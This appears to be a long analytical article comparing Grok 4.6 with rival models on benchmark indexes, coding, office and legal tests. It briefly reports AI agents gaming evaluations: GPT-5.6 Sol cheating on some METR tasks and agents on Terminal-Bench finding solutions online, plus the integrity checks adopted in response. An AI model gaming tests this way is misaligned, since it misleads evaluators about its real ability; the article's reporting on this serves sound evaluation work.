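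Musk had a better case a week later, on 20 August, when he shared a post showing Grok 4.6 at high effort and Opus 5 at max tied for first on the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, with 59 each (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ranked lower. This is a separate index for work that involves tools and many steps. A tie for first in the kind of work the model was built for is a real achievement, but people who saw only the number could easily confuse it with the overall ranking, where a score of 59 would have put Grok 4.6 fifth.

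### From 61 to 31

Artificial Analysis revised the index seven times between the release of Grok 4.6 and early December, ending with version 5.0.2. AA-Omniscience is the only test from August that remains, in a new edition without the easiest questions. Harder successors have replaced Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, SciCode, GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR entirely.

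| Test in version 5.0.2 | Kind of task | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% | 1538 Elo | 7.8 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 19.8% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | 2.9% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% | 46.2% | 4.6 |
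| AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers | 5% | 60.3% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | 21.5% | 2.2 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command-line work | 10% | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across several business apps | 5% | 67.0% | 3.4 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 17.2% | 0.9 |

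The tests are the ones Artificial Analysis lists for version 5.0.2, with the weights it published for 5.0.1. The points again add up to the published total of 31.

Most of the fall comes from the index dropping tests that Grok 4.6 had nearly mastered. Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR made up 28% of the index in August and supplied about 25 of the model's 61 points. Such tests are of little use for ranking the best models when most of them score around 90%, because the remaining differences are small and some may come from faulty questions. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench in June for the same reason.

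The replacement tests leave far more room for improvement. Grok 4.6 solves 88% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 17% in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Each model attempts the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science three times, so Grok 4.6's score of 2.9% means about six successes in 210 attempts. That test is tied for the largest weight in the index but adds less than half a point to Grok 4.6's total.

CritPt is an exception, because Grok 4.6's score rose from 19.7% to 40.0% even though the new version leaves out the 30 problems that leading models always solved. The second version must differ from the first in more than difficulty, or be graded differently, so the rise doesn't show that Grok 4.6 improved at physics.

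Grok 4.6 still scores about 60 when the August formula is applied to the current page's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, so the fall from 61 to 31 doesn't mean the model became half as capable. The change in effort setting can't explain the fall either. The earlier score is for high and the later one is for xhigh, which should have raised the score, if anything.

The two scores are averages over different sets of tests, so one can't be converted into the other. Doubling the version 5.0.2 score happens to give roughly the right August score for Grok 4.6, but it would fail for a model that did well on the old tests and badly on the new ones, or the reverse.

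### Grok 4.3 on two versions

An earlier revision of the index shows how unevenly a change of tests can affect models. On 7 June 2026, when Artificial Analysis was still using version 4.0, Grok 4.3 scored 53.2, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which copies Artificial Analysis's results. In August, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.6 at 61 and said this was 23 points above Grok 4.3, which means Grok 4.3's score had fallen to 38.

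Version 4.1, released on 16 June, caused nearly all of that. It introduced harder tests of office work, command-line work and customer service, and raised the weight of the agents category from 25% to 34%. Grok 4.3 was poor at this kind of work. Its GDPval-AA rating was 1085, which the formula would convert to a score of only 29% on the test with the largest weight.

Other models lost much less than Grok 4.3, which dropped 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 61.4 to 56 and GPT-5.5 from 60.2 to 55, about five points each. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been just behind Grok 4.3 with 51.5, but its 44 in the new version put it well ahead. Because the drop varies by model, subtracting a fixed number from the old scores won't make them comparable to the new ones.

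Mixing scores from different versions of the index can give very different results. Grok 4.6 scores 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 if both scores come from August, eight points higher if the Grok 4.3 score comes from early June, and 22 points lower if the Grok 4.6 score comes from December.

Small updates can cause a milder version of the same problem. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 at 57 and Grok 4.5 at 54. By 12 August, all four scores had risen by two or three points without any new release. The August update explains some of the rise, but the firm said most models moved by less than a point, and these four each gained more than that even allowing for rounding. Comparing Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5's July score would show an improvement of seven points instead of five.

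### Grok 4.7 and Musk's forecast

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026, 40 days after Grok 4.6. Musk had forecast that it would exceed all current models. On the day Grok 4.6 came out, the investor Gavin Baker predicted that its successor would be "significantly better" because it was a much larger model with Cursor and SpaceX data in its pretraining.

Baker was right. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort beats Grok 4.6 at high effort on all seven benchmarks in the table. The largest gain in percentage points is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 20.3% to 38.0%. The higher effort setting may account for some of the improvement, but in August, going from high to xhigh raised scores by only about a point on most of the tests where SpaceXAI reported both settings.

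Musk's forecast didn't hold, even on SpaceXAI's own figures:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1657 | 1487 | 1678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

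Grok 4.7 comes first in two of the seven, circuit design and legal work. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, leads in four and is almost 20 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

GPT-5.6 Sol still beats Grok 4.7 on DeepSWE and on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning. Musk could fairly object to a comparison with Fable 5.1, because the forecast was about the models available in August, but GPT-5.6 Sol was available then. The DeepSWE result is close, and Grok 4.7 ran that test at high instead of xhigh. The gap of almost four points on HealthBench Professional is harder to dismiss. Opus 5, the leader in August, is also missing from this table, though SpaceXAI includes it in a chart on the same page.

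A weaker forecast would have been fairly accurate. Grok 4.7 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven tests, one of them by less than a point, and SpaceXAI priced it the same as Grok 4.6.

### Where Grok 4.6 stands now

Grok 4.6 scores 31 on the index, below the median of 44 for models in its price class, which covers those with a blended input and output price above $1 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis marks Grok 4.6 as deprecated and recommends Grok 4.7 instead. It still measures the older model's performance, but every 18 hours instead of every six.

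Grok 4.6 has fallen from the top group to between Mistral Large 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In early November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, at 36, the same as Meta's inexpensive Muse Ember. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who collects the index scores, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0. Those scores come from slightly earlier editions of version 5, but the tests are nearly the same, so the comparison is reasonable.

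Newer rivals explain much of this, but the new tests probably hurt Grok 4.6 more than they hurt some models of its own generation. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same index score as Grok 4.6 in August, but according to SpaceXAI it scores 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 20.3% for Grok 4.6. That test has a 10% weight, so the 17-point difference is worth 1.7 points on the index. The gap barely showed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Grok 4.6 was level with the leading models.

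## Coding benchmarks

Grok 4.6 beats Grok 4.5 on all six coding benchmarks in SpaceXAI's model card. It gained about 12 points on DeepSWE and 10 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but only 2.5 on SWE-Marathon, the test with the longest tasks, even though SpaceXAI promotes the model mainly for long-running work.

Most of the scores below come from SpaceXAI's card, and the rivals' CursorBench scores come from Cursor's leaderboard. Both Groks ran at high effort. The rivals ran at max, except GPT-5.6 Sol on APEX-SWE, which ran at xhigh.

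| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | Gain | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.9% | 54.0% | 11.9 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26.0% | 15.7% | 10.3 | 43.5% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 61.3% | 56.6% | 4.7 | 63.6% | 64.9% | 60.6% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 66.7% | 3.2 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| APEX-SWE | 56.4% | 53.6% | 2.8 | 63.7% | 58.8% | 45.8% |
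| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 31.9% | 29.4% | 2.5 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |

Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Grok 4.6 on all six benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on CursorBench. Grok 4.6 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on three of the six and lower on the rest.

### The tasks and how testers grade them

CursorBench uses ambiguous requests from real sessions in Cursor, most of which involve several files. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark's tasks include finding bugs, restructuring code, planning and code review. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task in which the developer pastes in a stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) and adds only the word "fix". Cursor runs every model itself, in its own agent, and scores the result for correctness.

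APEX-SWE has two kinds of task. In integration tasks, the agent connects pieces of software that have to work together. In observability tasks, it finds the cause of a failure from telemetry (the logs and measurements that running software produces). Mercor, which created the test, ran Grok 4.6 in the Terminus-2 harness. The score is pass@1, the share of tasks the agent completes in one attempt.

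Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to test whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept an agent's change, which is a higher standard than whether the code works. The agent gets the project's files, its rules on testing and style, and a short description of the problem. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, these descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants.

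Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests check the code, and a maintainer's rubric covers matters such as style and whether the change breaks anything else. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker gets zero, as does a run that unfairly looks up the answer online. Grok 4.6's 61.3% is its average mark over five runs, not the share of tasks it solved. SpaceXAI reports the score for the full set of 150 tasks, which Cognition calls Extended, instead of the 100 hardest. Cognition ran Grok 4.6 in Grok Build.

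DeepSWE consists of long software engineering tasks written from scratch. Many other benchmarks reuse existing changes to public projects, which a model may have seen in training. The DeepSWE launch text describes tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages. The prompts are about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. Datacurve ran Grok 4.6 in mini-swe-agent, and the score is again pass@1.

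SWE-Marathon tasks can take hours and use millions of tokens. The agent's work goes through several layers of checks for errors and shortcuts, and the score is the share of tasks the agent resolves. Abundant AI ran Grok 4.6 in Grok Build and each rival model in its maker's harness.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, which the agent works on through a command line. Many go beyond ordinary programming and may require a musical score, a mechanical part or a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The task list in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) includes "medical-claims-processing" and "freecad-impeller". According to Scale Labs, the grader checks the result, such as whether a server started, and ignores the agent's own account of its work. The agent may use the internet but is told not to look for solutions to the task. Harbor, which hosts the benchmark, ran Grok 4.6 in Grok Build. Anthropic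 reported the benchmark under its former name, FrontierBench.

### How solid the gains are

The improvement on DeepSWE has the best support, because Datacurve tested Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 on the same version of the benchmark, in a harness that neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor built. Grok 4.6 solved 66% of the tasks, up from 54% for Grok 4.5, which closed about 60% of the gap between Grok 4.5 and Opus 5. It trails Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored 69%, and at the xhigh setting it ties with OpenAI's older GPT-5.5.

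On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.6 scored 10.3 points higher than the 15.7% SpaceXAI gives for Grok 4.5. Terminal-Bench published a higher score for Grok 4.5, 17.8% in Cursor's command-line agent, which reduces the gain to 8.2 points. That is still about six more tasks out of 74, so Grok 4.6 almost certainly did improve.

APEX-SWE doesn't support such a firm conclusion. In July, Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* gave Grok 4.5 a score of 51.2%, plus or minus 6.0. SpaceXAI's card gives the same model 53.6%. That 2.4-point difference is almost as large as the 2.8-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

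Grok 4.5 had the highest score of any model on the integration tasks, 65.0%. If integration and observability tasks count equally, it must have solved only about 37% of the observability tasks. SpaceXAI doesn't report Grok 4.6's score on each kind, so customers can't tell whether it got better at diagnosing failures, where Grok 4.5 was weaker.

FrontierCode falls somewhere in between. Five runs on each of 150 tasks should average out much of the luck, and a 4.7-point gain moved Grok from seventh to third among the nine models in the card. But SpaceXAI gives no margin of error, and only four points separate the top four models.

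### The longest tasks

Of the six benchmarks, SWE-Marathon comes closest to testing SpaceXAI's main claim for Grok 4.6, and the model does worst against its rivals on it. Grok 4.6 ranks sixth of eight, 18 points behind Opus 5. It also trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 17 points, although it beats that model on FrontierCode, DeepSWE, APEX-SWE and Terminal-Bench 3.0. SpaceXAI left SWE-Marathon out of its launch announcement.

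Grok 4.6's gain over Grok 4.5 may be due to chance. All eight scores in the card are consistent with 160 attempts per model. If that is the actual number, Grok 4.6 succeeded 51 times and Grok 4.5 succeeded 47 times, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points either way. Opus 5 would have succeeded 80 times, and its lead over Grok 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance.

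It's a little surprising that the DeepSWE gain didn't carry over. If an agent has to get all 20 stages of a job right and succeeds at each 94% of the time, it finishes the job 29% of the time. Raising 94% to 96% would be hard to notice on a single stage, but the agent would then finish the job 44% of the time. So if Grok 4.6 simply made fewer mistakes at each stage, its largest gains should have come on the longest tasks. My guess is that long jobs need something else that improved less, such as keeping to a plan or knowing when the work is finished.

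Later evidence from Cursor is consistent with this. In the autumn, Cursor released CursorBench 4.0, which added long tasks, and tested Grok 4.6 on it at all four effort levels. Opus 5 at max scored 46.6%, against 41.4% for Grok 4.6 at xhigh. On version 3.2, Grok 4.6 at xhigh had been almost a point ahead.

The change is larger at lower effort settings. On version 3.2, Opus 5 at low effort scored 62.8%, seven points below Grok 4.6 at high. On version 4.0, Opus 5 at low effort scored 40.7% and Grok 4.6 at high scored 40.4%, although Grok 4.6 wrote about 9,000 more tokens per task. Extra reasoning probably wouldn't close the gap.

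Grok 4.6 may also stop too early. At xhigh it averaged 56 steps per task on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 106 for Opus 5 at max and 88 for Grok 4.7 at xhigh, which scored 46.3%. SpaceXAI presents the low step count as efficiency, and on short jobs it is, but on long jobs some of the missing steps might have been useful. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.7 for longer on harder tasks that take several hours, which suggests that it also saw room for improvement on long jobs.

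Differences between harnesses could explain part of the SWE-Marathon gap, since each model ran in its own maker's software. An agent that works for hours depends on how its harness shortens old material and handles failed commands, so a weakness in Grok Build would lower Grok 4.6's score. Grok Build can't explain the CursorBench results, because Cursor ran those models in its own agent.

### 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 26% on 3.0

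The 88.4% that Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the 26.0% on version 3.0 come from different sets of tasks. Version 3.0 has harder tasks, which were tested on leading agents before being accepted. It also has longer jobs, more unusual subjects, and tasks that need GPUs or several connected machines.

Every model's score fell sharply, as Terminal-Bench's own results show:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
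|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The 88% result is somewhat reassuring for developers who want an agent for routine terminal work, but Grok 4.6 is likely to fail most jobs that are unusual or difficult.

The Grok models' scores seem to have fallen slightly more than their rivals' between versions 2.1 and 3.0. Grok 4.5 was level with Opus 4.8 on 2.1 and three points behind it on 3.0. Grok 4.6 was level with the leaders on 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis, but eight points behind Fable 5 on 3.0. This may be because Grok's training covered familiar programming work better than subjects such as music or mechanical design. Grok 4.6's two scores also come from different testers and harnesses, so the comparison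 is rough.

Cheating is another possible reason to distrust high scores on the older series. In its leaderboard integrity update, Terminal-Bench reported that some agents had found solutions on the internet, though nothing suggests that Grok 4.6 did. With that update, Terminal-Bench also began to require the full trajectory of every successful run on version 2.0. Version 3.0 makes some kinds of cheating harder by grading runs in a separate environment that the agent can't reach.

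The 26% is also out of date. Grok 4.6 scored 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and placed ninth, according to IntuitionLabs, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 58.2%. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task. Snorkel AI (2026) counts 66 remaining tasks, none of them new.

Two of the eight tasks had become so easy that all the latest models solved them every time. Removing these two would lower Grok 4.6's score from 26.0% to about 24%, which explains only part of the fall.

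### Cursor as developer and judge

With CursorBench, Cursor is grading a model it helped build. Anthropic has called Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model alongside its own, but that description fits less well now that Cursor belongs to SpaceX and has its own flagship model to sell.

Cursor doesn't seem to have rigged the test. Its July leaderboard put Fable 5 first, and its version 4.0 leaderboard puts Grok 4.6 at xhigh in 35th place out of 77. Cursor also marks Grok 4.5's scores with an asterisk because Cursor code leaked into that model's training data.

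The more likely problem is that the test resembles the training. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 on records of people working in Cursor, and CursorBench's tasks also come from people working in Cursor. Even if no task appears in both, the model has had a lot of training on how Cursor's users phrase requests and on the tools in Cursor's agent. That training will help people who use the model in Cursor, but it may not help those who use it elsewhere.

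The other tests give mixed evidence on how much this helped. Grok 4.6 at its high setting beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.7 points on CursorBench but trails it by 7.1 on DeepSWE, for which Datacurve supplied the tasks and ran the tests. Those results would fit with Grok 4.6 having an advantage on Cursor's benchmark. But its largest lead over Sol, more than 10 points, is on APEX-SWE, which is unconnected to Cursor.

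The leaked code also makes the gain over Grok 4.5 hard to interpret. If the leak raised only Grok 4.5's score, the real improvement is larger than 3.2 points. But Grok 4.6 could have gained some of the same advantage even without that data, through the examples Grok 4.5 wrote for it or through a shared pretrained model.

### Rivals' scores and effort levels

SpaceXAI compares its own results with the best published figure it could find for each rival. If anything, this should favor the rivals, but the effect is small where a second figure is available for comparison. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, SpaceXAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6% and Fable 5 at 34.1%, while the benchmark's launch post lists them at 34.4% and 33.8%.

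The one exception is Fable 5's FrontierCode score, which is 63.6% in the launch announcement but 64.9% in the card. Under its own rule, SpaceXAI would have used the higher number in both places. The card lists 63.6% as Opus 5's score, so someone may have copied the wrong model's score into the announcement. Cognition's public leaderboard can no longer confirm which score is correct because it now uses version 2.0, and the version 1.1 scores that Epoch AI charts cover only the 100 hardest tasks. Fable 5 leads Grok 4.6 by 2.3 points with the lower score and 3.6 with the higher.

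Grok 4.6 at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort used similar amounts of output on CursorBench 4.0, despite their different effort labels. Grok averaged 41,387 output tokens per task and Sol averaged 42,944, and Sol scored 1.3 points higher. Opus 5 at max wrote more than twice as many tokens as Grok 4.6 at high, so its lead came with much more reasoning. These ratios could be different on other tests.

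Independent testers got a similar ranking on a smaller set of tasks. In mid-August, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) added Grok 4.6 to its test of work with Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Each model tries each of the 21 tasks three times. In the results Ruby on Rails (2026) published on 2 September, Grok 4.6 had a success rate of 83%, compared with 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% for Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and 92% for Opus 5.

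With 63 runs per model, the gap between Grok 4.6 and Sol is one run. Opus 5's lead of about six runs is more convincing but could still be partly luck. The testers publish every command and code change, so readers can check how a model passed.

### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle, and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than the person, so the figure doesn't show how long it can keep working.

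METR last updated its list of time horizons on 8 May 2026, before Grok 4.6 was released, so the list has no figure for it. The latest Grok on the list is Grok 4, which METR added in July 2025. METR says it can't test every model and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so leaving Grok 4.6 out of a later update wouldn't be a judgment on the model.

A figure from the old set of tasks might not have been very useful anyway. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. It had already had difficulty measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

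METR published new results on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Any METR time horizon for Grok 4.6 would most likely come from these results. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. The six coding benchmarks in SpaceXAI's card wouldn't reveal a weakness like that, because they all give the agent a problem that someone else has chosen.

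## Tests of office and legal work

Grok 4.6 ranks higher in office and legal work than in coding. SpaceXAI's model card reports five office and legal tests, and the model comes first in two, second in two and third in one. Outside organizations ran all five in their own harnesses, so the results don't depend on Grok Build. Both Grok models ran at high effort, and the competing models ran at max effort.

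| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1753 | 1526 | 1849 | 1741 | 1728 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 | 1313 | 1715 | 1574 | 1502 |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | 47.1% | 60.6% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 63.2% | — | 60.9% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 12.9% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 2.5% |

The first two rows are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work. The other rows show the share of tasks or questions a model got right, with an especially strict standard for the legal test.

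### Turning comparisons into Elo ratings

Office work rarely has a single right answer. Two analysts can write different market reports that are both good, so a tester can't grade them with an answer key. Testers can instead use a pairwise comparison, in which a judge reads two reports on the same task without knowing who wrote them and picks the better one.

Elo, a rating system from chess, turns many such verdicts into one number per model. If one model's rating is d points above another's, this is the share of comparisons it should win:

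share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Opus 5 is 96 points above Grok 4.6 on GDPval-AA, so it should win about 63% of their comparisons under the Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−96/400)). By the same formula, Grok 4.6 should win about 52% against Fable 5, which is 12 points lower, and about 79% against Grok 4.5, which is 227 points lower. These percentages count a tie as half a win.

The 400 in the formula is a convention, and a tester could pick another number, but Artificial Analysis very likely uses 400. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, gives an example from the firm's older leaderboard, where a model rated 1890 had an implied win rate of roughly 67% against one rated 1769. The formula with 400 also gives 67% for that 121-point gap.

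Elo measures how often judges prefer a model's work, but not how strongly they prefer it. If two models do equally sound analysis but one always formats it a little better, that model could win nearly every comparison and end up hundreds of points ahead.

### GDPval-AA v2

OpenAI built the GDPval dataset from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Artificial Analysis uses 220 of its tasks, from 44 occupations. In one task, the agent acts as the audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. The agent can search the web and run code, and it has up to 250 turns.

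The judges are also AI models. Artificial Analysis picks one from a panel of three for each comparison. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the panel was GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Two are direct rivals of Grok 4.6 and none comes from SpaceXAI, so if judges favor models from their own family, that would probably hurt Grok.

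AI judges may also prefer different work than human experts do. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. That's encouraging, though OpenAI's grader was different from this panel.

Artificial Analysis reported in August that Grok 4.6's confidence interval overlapped with Fable 5's, but gave no figures. The late-November leaderboard in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists 95% intervals of ±18 to ±27 points for the top models. If the August intervals were about ±20 points, the margin on the gap between two models would be about ±28. Opus 5's lead of 96 points is far outside that margin. Grok 4.6's leads of 12 points over Fable 5 and 25 over GPT-5.6 Sol are within it, so the three models were effectively tied for second place.

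The improvement over Grok 4.5 is the best-supported result here, because the 227-point gap is many times the margin of error and both models ran at the same effort level.

### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase is closer to real office work. Its 91 tasks come from four projects, each representing several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. For each task, the agent has to find what it needs in hundreds of files, including Slack messages, emails and meeting transcripts that sometimes contradict each other. It then produces a document such as a financial model or a board presentation.

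Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes three kinds of grading. A checklist covers whether the agent followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Judges also compare pairs of submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the three grades into one rating by treating the checklist results as matches too, with the win going to the submission that does better on the checklist.

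Grok 4.6 scored 1577, level with Fable 5 at 1574 and well behind Opus 5 at 1715. Artificial Analysis found it strong on all three kinds of grading, so its score reflects good analysis as well as good-looking slides. It used about half as many turns as Opus 5.

Grok 4.6's AA-Briefcase result makes its GDPval-AA score more believable. GDPval-AA's tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on them or on close imitations, while AA-Briefcase's are private. If SpaceXAI had tuned Grok 4.6 to the public tasks, the model should have fallen behind Fable 5 on the private ones, and it didn't. It did somewhat worse relative to Opus 5, which leads it by 138 points on AA-Briefcase.

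A model with a high rating can still miss requirements in most tasks. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June, Fable 5 had the highest rating of any model, yet it met every item on the checklist in only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the items. Grok 4.6 has about the same rating as Fable 5, so its work probably has gaps in most tasks too.

### Ratings from different months

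Elo ratings can change without any change in the model. Fable 5 was rated 1818 on GDPval-AA v2 when Artificial Analysis introduced that version in June, and 1741 in SpaceXAI's August card. Comparing Grok 4.6's August rating with Fable 5's June rating would put Grok 65 points behind instead of 12 ahead.

Artificial Analysis (2026) then re-anchored both scales in September, and later changed how it calculates the ratings. Opus 5's rating has fallen from 1849 to 1730 on GDPval-AA and, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, from 1715 to 1653 on AA-Briefcase. Grok 4.6's AA-Briefcase rating is now 1538 at xhigh effort. The order of the models is mostly unchanged, but the August ratings can be compared only with other August ratings.

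### APEX-Agents, OfficeQA Pro and τ³-Banking

APEX-Agents tests agents on tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent works across simulated email, chat, documents and spreadsheets. Experts write a checklist for each task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets every item. Mercor, which created the test, measured Grok 4.6 at 57.5%, up from 47.1% for Grok 4.5.

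That gain of 10 points is probably real, but the model's third place doesn't mean much. The top seven models scored between 55.4% and 60.6%. If Mercor ran each of the 480 public tasks once, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about six points, which is more than the gap between first and seventh.

OfficeQA Pro tests models on questions about workplace documents. Databricks, a data software company, ran the test on four models, and Grok 4.6 came first with 63.2%. All four scores are consistent with a test of 133 questions, which would mean that Grok 4.6 answered 84 correctly, Opus 5 and Fable 5 answered 81 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 80. A lead of three questions could easily disappear in a second run. SpaceXAI gives no score for Grok 4.5, so the test doesn't show whether Grok 4.6 improved on it.

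τ³-Banking, which isn't in the card, tests customer service at a bank. The agent has to search a large, disorganized collection of bank documents for the right rule, and then carry out the right series of actions in the bank's systems. A customer who disputes a card payment, for example, might need several steps in the correct order. In August, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 at 50.7%, just behind Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. The later result of 43.3% makes even the second place doubtful. No bank would let an agent handle customers alone at either success rate.

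### Why 15.8% can lead the legal test

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In each task, an agent reads a client's files and writes something a lawyer could review, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Each task has a long checklist of criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents.

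Harvey gives no partial credit. It reasons that a memo on a business deal that catches eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful, because either of the two it misses could ruin the deal.

This rule produces low scores even for good work. In the private set of 120 tasks, the typical checklist has about 55 items. If a model met each item 97% of the time and its misses were independent, it would complete only about 19% of tasks (0.97^55). At 99% per item, it would still fail more than 40% of them.

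Real misses aren't independent. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 met 93.7% of the criteria and completed 18.3% of the tasks. If its misses were spread at random, it would have completed only about 3%, so they must be concentrated in certain tasks. On average, it missed roughly four criteria per failed task.

Vals AI also ran the August test, using the first version of the private set. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every submission, and the score is the average of their pass rates. Grok 4.6's score of 15.8% is equivalent to meeting every requirement on about 19 of the 120 tasks.

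Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met, so some of those failures were unavoidable. If each criterion was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks were impossible, and the highest possible score in August was about 86%. Grok 4.6 would then have completed about 18% of the remaining tasks.

Grok 4.6 leads Opus 5 by about five tasks, too few to be sure the lead is real. Scores can differ by almost as much depending on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 14.2% in its own version of the test, about three points above the score from Vals AI.

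But the other Grok models have also done well. Grok 4.5 narrowly beat Claude Opus 5 in August, and Grok 4.7 scored twice as high as Opus 5.5 in October. Three strong results in a row are unlikely to be luck, so SpaceXAI's models probably do have an advantage on this checklist.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.5%

GPT-5.6 Sol completed about three of the 120 legal tasks, although it was close to Grok 4.6 on every other test in the table except AA-Briefcase. The gap of 16 tasks is too large to be due to chance. It also doesn't seem to come from one bad run, because OpenAI's newer models scored far below Grok 4.7 when Vals AI ran the updated test in October.

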